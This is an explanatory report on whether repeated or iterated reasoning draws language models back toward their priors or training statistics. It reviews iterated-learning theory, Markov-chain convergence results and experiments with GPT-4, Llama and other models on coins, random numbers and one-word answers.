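# Does Repeated Reasoning Pull a Language Model Back Toward Its Training Data?

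## What does it mean to say that repeated reasoning returns to the training data?

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers set its numerical parameters, called weights, in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across billions or trillions of tokens of books, news and web pages. In post-training, developers use chosen examples and reinforcement learning to turn that predictor into an assistant. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. Many recent models write out their reasoning, sometimes at great length, before they answer. This has raised the worry that the longer a model works from its own words, the more its answer may reflect patterns learned in training and the less it may reflect the question. The worry is hard to test because "repeated reasoning", "returns"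 and "training data" can each mean several things.

### How a model comes to depend on its own words

A language model generates text one token at a time. *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents the text so far as a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₜ. From this sequence, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the end, and feeds the longer sequence back into the model. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature makes those probabilities more or less even.

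A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples the task is to double a country's telephone code. Given "Japan", ChatGPT wrote that the code is 81 and then that the answer is 162. When the worked examples in the prompt contained only questions and final answers, with no intermediate step, it got the answer wrong. If z₁, …, zₕ are the steps written so far, the next step comes from

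zₕ₊₁ ~ P( · | prompt, z₁, …, zₕ).

This formula doesn't distinguish what the user supplied from what the model generated. If the first step had given Japan's code as 82, the natural continuation would have been 164.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) documents an effect of this kind over the many turns of a long task. Once a model's own mistakes are in the text, it becomes more likely to make another, and larger models are no less prone to this. But Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on kept their accuracy steady at turn 100 even when the entire earlier history was wrong. Language models generate text based on what came before, but experiments are needed to measure how much bias this passes along.

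### What exactly repeats

People use the phrase "repeated reasoning" for set-ups that differ in how much earlier text the model sees. In one long chain of thought, the model sees the question and all its earlier steps as it writes. In a conversation, it can give a complete answer and then a new one with its earlier answers still in view. In a third set-up, a fresh call receives only the previous output and a standing instruction. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, calls the updating rule "append" when the history is kept and "replace" when only the latest output is kept. In either case, a round is one pass in which the model receives its own earlier output and produces a new one.

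Repeating a question in separate calls can give the opposite result from repeating it within one conversation. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, asked models the same question 30 times each way. When they asked GPT-4o for a random digit from 0 to 9, it gave 7 about 70% of the time in separate calls. Within one conversation, where it could see its earlier digits, it gave each digit about 10% of the time. On four-option questions that asked for a random choice, the favourite answer's share fell on average from 0.77 in separate calls to 0.29 in one conversation, close to an even 0.25. On questions about preferences, it fell less, from 0.89 to 0.68.

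So repetition weakened a habit there when the model could see its earlier answers. *AMEL* (2026) reports the opposite for models that make a series of judgements. They lean toward their own previous verdicts, and five one-sided turns shift them as far as fifty do. The instruction probably explains much of the difference. A request for random digits gives the model a reason not to repeat 7, whereas a run of earlier verdicts looks like a standard to follow. Earlier answers can also introduce errors into later ones. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) shows a conversation in which the user asks for code for one method of mapping data (UMAP) and later for another (t-SNE). With its first reply in the context, the model copied a distance setting from the old code into the new and introduced a bug. Without that reply, it wrote correct code.

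A fresh call to a language model carries over nothing from earlier calls except the output that someone passes on. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict his total lifespan. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and the next call received only that new age. They ran 100 chains for 12 rounds each. The age that began a chain can influence the last prediction only through the numbers in between, so much less information carries over than in a conversation or a chain of thought.

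None of these set-ups changes the model's weights. Retraining a model on its own outputs is a different process, in which each generation gets new weights by training on the previous generation's text. This can lead to model collapse, the loss of rare cases. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), if the loop includes no human data, the distribution shrinks in the limit to a single outcome. Findings from 2026 on retraining differ. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy and found that these mostly persisted or faded over later cycles. The traits grew reliably only when preference training continued from the previous cycle's weights. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tracked grammar and word use instead of personality, and found that ten generations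 of self-training amplified the models' biases and that rare forms disappeared first.

### Which training statistics?

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1, 96 prompts such as "Name a vegetable. Reply with one word only." Each model received each prompt eight times. "Carrot" made up 92% of the answers to the vegetable prompt.

If the models simply echoed corpus frequency, meaning how often something occurs in the pretraining text, potato should have been the most common answer. It is roughly three times as common a word as carrot in the frequency list that Parikh used, yet it made up only 4 of 828 answers. Only 14 of the 96 categories had a favourite that was also the most frequent word among the answers given. Sampling from the same answers in proportion to word frequency would have given the favourite an average share of 12%, but its actual share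 was 63%. Frequency does matter somewhat, since more common words tended to collect more answers in most categories. However, this test measures how often "potato" occurs anywhere, not how often it occurs as an example of a vegetable, and a count of the latter might well favour carrot.

A model's direct-answer distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to possible answers when it must answer without reasoning. This can differ from what it says after a chain of thought. Parikh could switch reasoning off in 25 of the models, and 22 of those gave more conventional answers with reasoning on. On average, answers given with reasoning were about one and a half times as likely under the other models' pooled answers as those given without it. This fits the worry that reasoning pulls a model back toward its training data. But agreement with other models is only a rough proxy for any statistic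 of the training text, and one-word answers require little reasoning.

A model's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to possible answers before it takes account of the evidence in the question. "Name a vegetable" contains almost no evidence, so the prior and the direct-answer distribution are nearly the same. If the question adds that the vegetable is the usual ingredient of French fries, the direct answer changes to potato, while carrot remains the most likely answer under the prior. Zhu and Griffiths found a less obvious difference between the two in GPT-4. They gave it the results of ten coin flips and asked for the coin's chance of heads, then generated new flips from its estimate and asked again in a fresh call. Over many rounds, the estimates gathered near 0 and 1. The prior's tilt toward these values barely shows in a single estimate, because the ten flips mostly outweigh it.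 Some authors use "prior" to mean what this report calls the direct-answer distribution.

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) shows how much post-training can add to what a model learned in pretraining. Ansari computed the exact probability that a model gives to each integer when a user asks for a random one, and compared models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches them to follow requests. For the range 1 to 30, the pretrained version of Google's gemma-3-4b spread its probability fairly evenly, without favoring 17. The tuned version gave 17 a probability of 0.9996. Qwen3-1.7B slightly favored 17 before tuning and gave 15 a probability close to 1 afterwards. Tuning made the distribution less even in all 15 pairs of models, and the models avoided round numbers only after tuning.

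For ordinary categories such as vegetables, post-training seems to strengthen existing preferences more than it creates new ones. When Parikh gave pretrained models about six leading candidates per category, they already ranked the eventual favourite first in 56–68% of categories, against 17% by chance. The result was different with a freer prompt, "pick a word", to which the 105 models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. The pretrained version of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate stages, never chose that word in 199 tries. After fine-tuning on example replies, it chose it in 14% of tries, although the word occurs in only 395 of the 2.15 million examples. A chain of thought that drifted toward the number 17 or "serendipity" would be returning to something learned in training, but hardly to the statistics of the web. Anyone testing for a return therefore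 has to specify beforehand which distribution the model would be returning to (the reference distribution).

### What it is to settle

The vocabulary for "returns" comes from the mathematics of repeated processes, and is best illustrated when each step is a fresh call to the model. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) asked models to rephrase a sentence repeatedly, passing on only the latest version. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue", a cycle of length two. A fixed point would be a sentence that the model outputs unchanged. From the same opening sentence, Llama-3.1-8B came to alternate between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue".

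With sampling, the sentence may never stop changing, but the probability of each possible sentence can settle. As an invented example, suppose each round turns "begin" into "start" with probability 0.2 and "start" into "begin" with probability 0.1, and changes nothing else. Imagine a large number of these chains, a third at "begin" and two thirds at "start". In the next round, one fifteenth of all the chains leave "begin" (1/3 × 0.2) and one fifteenth arrive there (2/3 × 0.1), so the proportions stay the same. A distribution that stays the same after another round is called a stationary distribution. If P is the table of probabilities for moving from each sentence to each other one, a stationary distribution π satisfies πP = π.

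*Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) uses "attractor" to mean a fixed point, a stable region or a recurring set of states toward which nearby states move under repeated updates. The starting states that lead to an attractor form its basin of attraction, much as rain falling on one side of a ridge drains into one river. With sampling, a starting state near the boundary between two basins can end up at either attractor.

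These terms fit a single long chain of thought less well. Its text only grows, so it can never return to an earlier state. The terms can only describe something derived from the text, such as the answer the model would give if it stopped reasoning at that point.

### Three claims inside one

The claim that repeated reasoning returns a model to its training data means that the outputs converge, that the result does not depend on where they started, and that it matches some statistic of the training. Evidence for convergence is the easiest to get. It consists of later rounds that change the output less, switch it among a few forms, or leave its distribution unchanged.

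None of that implies forgetting. A process with several attractors can settle every time and still carry its starting point to the end, because the start decides which basin it is in. Geng and colleagues cite a general inequality that makes the point precisely. Let X and Y be two starting distributions over sentences, and measure the gap between them by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero only when they are identical. After one round under the same rule,

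D(XP ‖ YP) ≤ D(X ‖ Y).

A round can never widen the gap, but it may leave it unchanged. For every start to end in the same distribution, the process must have a single set of recurring states and must not cycle through them at a fixed period. Geng and colleagues note that language models are not guaranteed to meet either condition. The direct test is to start the process from different places and compare where it ends. In a chain of thought, the experimenter also has to decide which part of the start to vary. Reasoning ought to be able to discard a bad first guess while keeping the question, so a finding that first guesses stop affecting the result would be good news.

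A process can converge and forget its starting point without returning to training data. Repeatedly pressing the cosine key on a calculator set to radians brings the display near 0.739 from any starting number, with no training data involved. Similarly, a model that multiplies 27 by 14 correctly will reach 378 whatever it guessed first. To show that training statistics pull the answers, a researcher needs an independent measurement of the reference distribution and a question on which that distribution and the evidence disagree. The answers must also change during reasoning, because a model that answers "carrot" both before and after matches its direct-answer distribution perfectly without having moved toward it. Zhu and Griffiths build on a theorem showing that, for learners that meet its conditions, the process converges to the prior regardless of where it starts.

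## When does theory predict a return to the prior?

The theorem that Zhu and Griffiths build on comes from research into how human languages change. People learn a language from others who also had to learn it. Iterated learning models this process as a chain in which each learner infers something from the data the previous learner produced, then produces data for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where the chain leads if every learner follows Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising beliefs in light of evidence. Whether it leads back to the prior depends on how the learners choose among hypotheses and on what data they see.

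### Why learners who sample end at their prior

Write h for a hypothesis, such as a grammar or a coin's chance of heads, and d for data, such as a few sentences or tosses. All learners share a prior p(h), and they know how probable each hypothesis makes any data, p(d|h). A round has two steps. The learner sees d and draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior, meaning its probabilities after seeing the data:

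p(h|d) = p(d|h) p(h) / p(d).

Here p(d) is the probability of the data averaged over all hypotheses. The learner then draws new data from p(d|h), where h is the hypothesis it just drew, and the next learner sees only those data.

Now imagine a large number of such chains running side by side, and suppose that in some round their hypotheses happen to follow the prior. The data they generate then follow p(d). In the next round, the probability of a hypothesis h is

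Σ p(h|d) p(d) = Σ p(d|h) p(h) = p(h),

where the sums run over all possible data. The first equality puts in Bayes' rule, and p(d) cancels. The second holds because the probabilities of all possible data under one hypothesis add up to 1. So the prior is a stationary distribution of the chain.

This shows only that a chain already at the prior stays there. To show that chains starting elsewhere converge to it, Griffiths and Kalish point out that the two steps of a round form a Gibbs sampler. This algorithm samples from a joint distribution of two quantities by repeatedly drawing each one given the current value of the other. Here the joint distribution is p(d|h)p(h). Known results about Gibbs samplers therefore apply, including that the distance to the stationary distribution shrinks geometrically with the number of rounds. Intuitively, the first learner's evidence enters the chain only once,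 while the prior enters in every round.

Convergence still requires a single set of recurring states. If two languages differ on every object and speakers never make mistakes, each learner correctly identifies the previous learner's language, so the first language lasts forever.

The amount of data per round affects how fast the chain converges, but not the distribution it converges to. In *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, Griffiths and Kalish (2005) simulated learners choosing among 260 tiny languages. When each learner saw ten examples, some languages stayed dominant for hundreds of rounds, so anyone who had watched only the first hundred might well have concluded that the chain would stay with one language. Over 10,000 rounds, the share of time spent on each language still matched the prior.

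### Picking the most probable hypothesis

Many learners, and many programs, choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability instead of sampling one at random. Griffiths and Kalish compare the two strategies in a simple case. Two languages, A and B, agree on half of all objects, and each learner hears one word used for one object. If speakers make a mistake 5% of the time and the prior favours A by 60 to 40, A ends up with 60% of the speakers when learners sample, but 95%, by Griffiths and Kalish's formula, when they always choose the more probable language.

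The reason is that every maximising learner chooses A when the languages agree on the object, because the word then gives no clue. A learner whose teacher spoke B therefore adopts A more than half the time. A learner whose teacher spoke A adopts B only if the teacher misspeaks about an object on which the languages differ, which happens 2.5% of the time. The result is the same 95% for any prior on A between 50% and 95%, so we can infer from it which language the learners favour but not how strongly.

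Maximising doesn't always exaggerate the prior, though. Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, simulated learners with three hypotheses, to which the prior gave probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Sampling learners reproduced these probabilities. Maximising learners ended at one third each when each learner passed one symbol to the next, and at 0.83, 0.15 and 0.03 when each passed two. These results fit hypotheses that each produce their own symbol with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. (The caption to the results refers to a different set of hypotheses, which doesn't produce these figures.) With one symbol, the evidence narrowly outweighs the prior even for the least likely hypothesis (0.1 × 0.8 against 0.7 × 0.1), so each learner chooses the hypothesis that favours the symbol it received. With two symbols, the pair is sometimes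 mixed, and the prior then decides between the two hypotheses it favours.

Ferdinand and Zuidema also found that a chain of learners who sample no longer ends at the prior when two of them teach each new learner. The data can then come from a mixture of hypotheses, which none of the learners considers possible.

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) extend the analysis to language models, assuming learners who maximise. They conclude that the chain eventually settles on a single hypothesis at a peak of the prior. Roughly, each learner balances agreement with the previous learner's data against prior probability. The previous hypothesis already agrees best with the data, so a learner switches only to a hypothesis with a higher prior probability, and the prior probability of the chain's hypothesis never falls. This assumes that the data accurately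 represent the hypothesis behind them. A few unrepresentative examples can push a learner to a less probable hypothesis, which is why Ferdinand and Zuidema's maximising learners keep moving among all three hypotheses.

A language model that sees examples in its prompt generates more of them without stating a hypothesis. Ren and colleagues argue that, given enough examples from a model with the same prior, this amounts to choosing the most probable hypothesis and generating from it. But Griffiths and Kalish had shown that a learner that averages its predictions over all hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities, produces the same chain of data as one that samples a hypothesis from the posterior. An ideal Bayesian model that samples its text at temperature 1 averages in this way, so its chain should reproduce the prior. Lower temperatures bring the model closer to maximising, which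 makes it more likely to exaggerate the prior.

Ren and colleagues tested their account on a task where a model had to infer which of five objects switch on a light. In each round, the model produced a rule and then generated examples for the next round. Its probability gradually concentrated on one of the 243 possible rules, and did so faster at lower temperatures. To introduce a bias, they renamed one object "screen" and added a sentence to the prompt about turning off the screen after the experiment. Rules with the screen off then tended to dominate. When the starting evidence was weak, this happened under five of six versions of the prompt.

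The experimenters couldn't measure the prior directly in this task, because the model needs at least one example before it can state a rule. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the chains converge and that a bias can steer them, but weaker evidence that they match the prior. It also shows that "the prior" may have little to do with training data. In the theorem, the prior covers whatever makes a hypothesis easy to adopt, and here a sentence in the prompt was enough to change how easily the model adopted one. Training itself also produces tendencies besides favoring what is frequent. In their study of retraining, Guo and colleagues also list preferences for simple patterns and for text that is coherent from one word to the next.

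Ren and colleagues came closer to testing the role of corpus frequency with a task in which models invented acronyms, using their previous batch of 20 as examples. They counted an acronym as easy if it was a reasonably common English word. The share of easy acronyms rose to about 94% when the first batch contained four of them, and reached 44% when it contained two.

### One coin and three kinds of memory

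How much earlier data a chain retains can matter more than how its learners choose. This is easy to calculate for a coin with an unknown chance of heads. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, describe the learner's beliefs about the coin with a Beta distribution. Beta(1,1) treats every chance of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each head adds 1 to the first number, and each tail adds 1 to the second. The mean is the first number divided by the sum of both. After 9 heads and 1 tail, Beta(1,1) becomes Beta(10,2), with a mean of 10/12, or 0.833.

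**Only the latest tosses are kept.** The learner draws an estimate from Beta(10,2), a program makes ten tosses of a coin with that chance of heads, and the next learner sees only those ten tosses. If the expected estimate in one round is m, the next is (1 + 10m)/12, which is one sixth of the way from m to 0.5. Starting from the observed 0.9, the expected estimate goes to 0.833, 0.778, 0.731, 0.693 and 0.661, and after twelve rounds it is 0.545.

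The chains return to Beta(1,1), which is flat, so in the long run each chain moves over the whole range from 0 to 1 and only their average settles at 0.5. With 100 tosses per round, halving the average's distance from 0.5 would take 35 rounds instead of about four.

Reali and Griffiths ran a relay like this with people. The first person in each of ten chains saw ten coin flips with a 9 to 1 split and predicted the next ten. The next person saw those predictions as their ten flips, and so on for five people. In nine of the ten chains, the predictions moved toward an even split. The best-fitting prior was Beta(4.38, 4.38), under which predictions would move nearly half the distance to 0.5 in each round. In the tenth chain, the first person predicted ten tails, and the predictions stayed extreme. Reali and Griffiths could account for this with a prior that allows a small chance of a trick coin.

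When the same experimenters used made-up words for objects instead of coins, the chains moved in the opposite direction. By the fourth person, every object had just one of its two names. In a single round, people had roughly matched the frequencies they saw, so their preference for one name per object was too weak to notice until the chain amplified it.

In the coin example, the result also depends on how the learner reports its belief. Under a flat prior, the most probable chance of heads is the observed share. A learner who reports this value after seeing ten heads in a row puts the chance at 1, and no tail can occur after that. The average over chains stays at 0.9, but nine chains in ten end at all heads and the tenth at all tails. If the learner instead reports the mean of its posterior, the average follows the same path to 0.5 as it does when the learner samples from the posterior. The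 estimates stay closer together, though, with a long-run standard deviation of 0.22 instead of 0.29. A model that reports its posterior mean each time could therefore return to the centre of its prior without reproducing the prior's shape.

Forgetting also depends on each round passing on no more data than the last. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) shows that increasing the data slightly each round preserves the original language, as long as the possible languages form a discrete set. The data must grow faster when learners estimate a coin's chance of heads, which can take any value from 0 to 1. If successive rounds have 10, 40, 90, 160 tosses and so on, the expected estimate never falls below 0.79.

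**The question stays in view.** Suppose each learner sees the original 9 heads and 1 tail as well as the latest ten tosses. The same proof applies, with the posterior given the question in place of the prior. The chain now converges to Beta(10,2), which has a mean of 0.833, wherever it starts. From a first guess of 0.2, the expected estimate reaches 0.77 after three rounds and 0.82 after five.

This chain converges to the same answer whatever its first guess, but that answer is the one the evidence supports. Ren and colleagues' light task offers a rough comparison. In one version, the models started from eight examples. When each round passed on only newly generated examples, GPT-3.5, an early-2020s model, produced final rules that fitted an average of 4.8 of the original eight. When GPT-3.5 also checked each rule against the original eight and revised it, the average rose to 7.0. When an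 outside program did the checking, the average was 7.7.

**The learner keeps every output and counts it as evidence.** The third learner starts from Beta(10,2), generates one toss at a time, and treats each result as if it had observed that toss in the world. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. The urn starts with 10 balls marked "heads" and 2 marked "tails". Each time a ball is drawn at random, it goes back in with another of the same kind.

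The first draw moves the share of heads from 0.833 to either 0.846 or 0.769. By the hundredth, no single draw can move it by as much as 0.01, so each chain settles at its own limit. About one in nine ends below 0.7, and one in ten ends above 0.95. The average across all chains stays at exactly 0.833, because a share of p rises with probability p and falls with probability 1 − p, by amounts that make the expected change zero. The limits follow Beta(10,2), as if each chain had sampled one estimate from the posterior at the start and used it to generate every later draw.

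After 1,000 draws, the ten tosses in the question make up less than 1% of the evidence, but the average hasn't moved because the learner's own outputs carry the question's evidence forward, with noise added. So diluting the question with more and more generated text is not enough to bring back the prior.

### Which of these resembles a chain of thought?

In ordinary chain of thought, the question and all the earlier steps stay in the context, so the urn is the closest match. Asking for a new answer in a fresh call that includes the question and the latest draft is more like the second case. Passing on only the answer, as Zhu and Griffiths did with GPT-4, corresponds to the relay in which only the latest tosses are passed on. A system that periodically replaces its working with a summary would resemble that relay only if the summary also left out the question.

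The urn is only a loose analogy for a model's reasoning. A toss of the learner's own coin gives no information about the real one, but a step in a calculation can let the model use information it couldn't use before. If it works out 27 × 14 as 270 + 108, its confidence that the answer is 378 should rise sharply. Standard Bayesian theory doesn't account for this, because it assumes the learner already knows everything that follows from its evidence.

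Language models also aren't exact Bayesians, and Zhu and Griffiths caution that neural networks are far from the ideal learners in the theorem. Small departures could matter over a long chain. Suppose the urn works as before 95% of the time, but 5% of the time a fair coin decides which ball to add. The average now drifts toward 0.5, but only to about 0.77 after 1,000 draws. Such errors accumulate more and more slowly because each new draw counts for less against the evidence already in the urn.

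A larger return to the prior would require some other mechanism, such as the model attending less to the question as the text grows while its prior stays as strong. The urn would then behave more like the relay. Whether models do this has to be tested by experiment.

### What each case would look like in measurements

An experimenter can measure a model's belief at two points in time but can't see what the model treats as evidence. Let b be the probability the model initially assigns to an answer. Over many chains, the experimenter can plot the later change in that probability against b and fit a straight line.

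If something pulls beliefs toward a common value c, the expected change is

−k(b − c),

where k is the fraction of the distance that the belief covers. The line slopes downward: high beliefs fall and low ones rise. For the relay with ten fresh tosses, k is 1/6 per round and c is 0.5. With the question in view, k is 6/11 and c is 0.833. Both slopes are negative. What distinguishes a return to the prior from a return to the evidence is c, the belief at which the expected change is zero. And since the evidence differs from one question to the next, estimating c properly takes many chains on the same question.

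Entrenchment gives a line that slopes upward. If a model starts out undecided about a claim, reaches a belief of 0.7 from the evidence, and later counts the same evidence again as if it were new, its belief rises to 0.84. If it had first reached 0.3, its belief would have fallen to 0.16. In both cases, the belief moves further from 0.5 without any new evidence.

For a coherent Bayesian, the slope is zero because the expected future belief equals the present belief. This is called the martingale property, and it means the learner can't predict which way its belief will move on average. Before seeing the data, the learner expects its posterior for h to be Σ p(h|d)p(d), which equals p(h) by the same cancellation as before. Intuitively, someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow already has a reason to be more confident today. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*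 (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses this property to study learning from examples in a prompt, and a measure called the Martingale Score uses the slope to assess reasoning.

A negative slope can also result from good reasoning. Suppose a model's first impressions are overconfident, so that claims it gives a probability of 0.9 are true only 70% of the time, and claims it gives 0.1 are true 30% of the time. If it then reasons perfectly, it ends at 1 for every true claim and 0 for every false one. The average belief falls from 0.9 to 0.7 in the first group and rises from 0.1 to 0.3 in the second. The slope is −0.5 and c is 0.5, just as if a flat prior had pulled the beliefs toward the middle, but the individual beliefs end at 0 and 1. The experimenter therefore needs to know the correct answers, or at least to look at more than averages.

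A slope of zero also doesn't prove that the reasoning is sound. The urn has the martingale property even though its learner treats its own outputs as observations. The maximising learner with a flat prior has it too, and its chains all end in certainty. This kind of lock-in shows up instead in chains that start from the same question but end far apart, and whose early outputs predict where they end.

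### A language model as a Markov chain

One theoretical result seems to hold regardless of these distinctions. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) treat a language model as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. They prove that any model with a finite context window (the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once) has exactly one stationary distribution, which it approaches whatever the prompt.

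In this construction, the state is all the text in the window, and each new token produces the next state. With a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens, the number of states is finite, on the order of T to the power K. Until the window is full, each new token makes the text longer, so no state can recur. After that, each new token replaces the oldest one. Because the model gives every token a probability above zero, any full window can turn into any other within K steps. The full windows therefore form a single recurring set with no fixed period, which is enough for a unique stationary distribution.

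This appears to contradict the urn model, in which each chain converges to its own limit. The two differ because an urn keeps every ball, but when a language model writes for long enough, the question drops out of its context window, followed by all of its early steps.

As long as the question and the reasoning fit into the window together, nothing has dropped out, and the chain is still passing through states that the stationary distribution leaves out altogether. The guarantee starts only after K steps. From then on, the gap between the probability of any state after n steps and its stationary probability is at most

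(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where ⌊n/K⌋ is the number of complete windows of text generated so far, and ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. These probabilities have to add up to 1 over all possible full windows. According to Zekri and colleagues' figures for GPT-3, a model from 2020, there are more than 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ of those, so ε is smaller than 1 in 10⁹⁶⁰⁰. The bound then guarantees practically nothing until the model has written more than 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ tokens. They illustrate it with an ε of one in a million, which no model of that size could have.

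A real model may settle much sooner than the bound guarantees. Zekri and colleagues measured the speed of convergence in a toy model with two tokens and a window of three. At temperature 1 it took about 300 steps to converge, a hundred times the length of its window. At temperature 2 it took 30, and at 0.2 it hadn't converged after a million. Real systems can also break the theorem's assumptions. Greedy decoding and methods that exclude improbable tokens set some probabilities to zero, so there may be several recurring sets, and the prompt can affect which one the text ends up in. Most reasoning also comes to an end, because the program stops when the model produces a token that marks the end of its answer.

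Zekri and colleagues interpret the stationary distribution as reflecting how often the model saw certain tokens in pretraining. In their toy model, the distribution strongly favoured the training sequences. But their proof doesn't establish this link to the training data. It holds for any weights that give every token a nonzero probability, so even an untrained model with random weights has a unique stationary distribution.

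## Where do answers settle when a model is fed its own earlier answers?

The theorem applies most directly when each round is a fresh call containing only data generated from the model's last answer, because the experimenter then controls everything that passes between rounds. Zhu and Griffiths ran such chains with GPT-4 on nine tasks, including ones about coins, lifespans and cake baking times. The answers settled within twelve rounds, but it is harder to tell whether they settled at GPT-4's prior.

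### Passing on only the data

Zhu and Griffiths set the temperature to 1 so that GPT-4 would sample its answers as the theorem assumes. They estimated that the distribution of answers stopped changing after one round for coins, two for lifespans and eleven for films' box-office takings. The figure for coins is odd, because they also say those estimates moved gradually toward 0 and 1. Their test of convergence may explain this. They used the Mann–Whitney test for at least some of the other tasks, and it checks whether the numbers in one group tend to be larger than those in another. When estimates spread evenly from the middle toward both ends, neither group tends to be larger, so the test finds no change.

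For everyday quantities, GPT-4's most common final answers matched those from similar chains of people. This comparison was made by eye, because the human results were available only as published graphs. The distributions sometimes differed elsewhere. For example, GPT-4's estimates of how long pharaohs reigned were more realistic than people's, which were too high, apparently because people assume modern lifespans.

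The match is less convincing for coins. Zhu and Griffiths liken GPT-4's two peaks to the results of Reali and Griffiths's experiment on words. But on coin flips, GPT-4's task, nearly all the human chains moved toward an even split. Zhu and Griffiths also compare the peaks with the distribution of phrases about probability in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts. This is their only comparison of an endpoint with a frequency in text, and the phrases concern probability in general, not coins.

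A stricter check is whether the recovered prior predicts judgements that GPT-4 makes outside the chain. Zhu and Griffiths tried this with a task about genes. GPT-4 read how many of 16 DNA fragments had a gene switched on without a certain protein, and how many of another 16 had it on with the protein. It then estimated two strengths between 0 and 1: w₀ for background causes and w₁ for the protein. If the protein can only switch the gene on, a fragment with the protein has the gene on with probability

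1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁).

If the protein can only switch it off, the probability is w₀(1 − w₁). With w₀ = 0.3 and w₁ = 0.7, that is 0.09, compared with 0.79 if the protein can only switch it on. A program used such probabilities to draw the counts for the next round.

Once the chains had settled, Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 for new judgements about samples of 8, 16 and 32 fragments. They compared its answers with the predictions of three Bayesian models that differed only in their prior. One prior was flat, one came from research on people and favoured a few strong causes, and one came from the chains. The table gives each model's typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its correlation with GPT-4's answers.

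| Prior | Protein switches gene on: correlation | Error | Protein switches gene off: correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Few, strong causes | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Recovered from chains | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

The recovered prior did best when the protein switched the gene on. When the protein switched it off, the recovered prior had the highest correlation, but the flat prior had a slightly lower error. Even where the recovered prior did best, its advantage over the flat prior was small, and an error of about 0.2 means that none of the models predicted GPT-4's judgments closely. The chains probably reflect something about how GPT-4 judges causes, but these results are modest evidence that the recovered prior is GPT-4's own.

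The endpoint also depends on the program that generates the data. To estimate when GPT-4 expects superhuman AI, Zhu and Griffiths had a program pick a year for human-level AI at random, with each year between 2024 and GPT-4's last prediction equally likely. GPT-4 then predicted when superhuman AI would follow. The chains settled on a median of 2042. The theorem guarantees that such a chain ends at the prior only if the model also assumes that each year in that range is equally likely for human-level AI. GPT-4 may well assume something else, such as that the two dates are close together.

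*Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) points out that a chain can settle even when no single set of probabilities fits the model's answers. In an invented example, a model answers two yes-or-no questions, A and B. Given an answer to B, it gives the same answer to A 90% of the time, but given an answer to A, it gives the same answer to B only 10% of the time. No single set of probabilities for the pair allows both rates. The chain still settles if a program repeatedly picks one of the questions at random and asks it again, and the answers then match half the time. If the program instead alternates between the questions and records the pair after each answer to B, the answers match 10% of the time.

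Choi and colleagues therefore describe the endpoint as a compromise among the model's answers, though it can still be useful. They asked Llama-3.1-8B for random integers from 0 to 99, repeatedly replacing one of 16 numbers while showing the model the other 15. With the base model, this brought the numbers much closer to an even spread than asking for each one separately. The instruction-tuned model still showed some of its bias toward certain numbers.

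### A settled chain without a prior

Nearly deterministic answers could explain GPT-4's two peaks for coins more simply than a prior that favors trick coins. The theorem assumes that the model samples its answers, but *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows that some models answer almost deterministically even at temperature 1. This can happen when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. If that answer is always the observed share of heads, each chain ends at all heads or all tails, and the fraction ending at all heads matches the average share of heads at the start, as in the earlier coin example.

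Zhu and Griffiths started their chains with chances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which average 0.5. A model that only repeated the share it observed would therefore also have produced two equal peaks, with about two thirds of its chains at exactly 0 or 1 by round 12. Cui and Yu call such an endpoint a "false prior" because the procedure creates it even if the model has no preference about coins.

Starting chains from different numbers of heads and comparing where they end can reveal these cases. If the model samples from a posterior, the starting point shouldn't matter in the long run. GPT-4o mini failed this test. More of its chains ended at all heads when they started with more heads, in the proportion expected of a model that repeats the share of heads it observes. Two Claude models' estimates settled around 0.5 from every start, while Llama-3.1-70B's clustered toward the low end.

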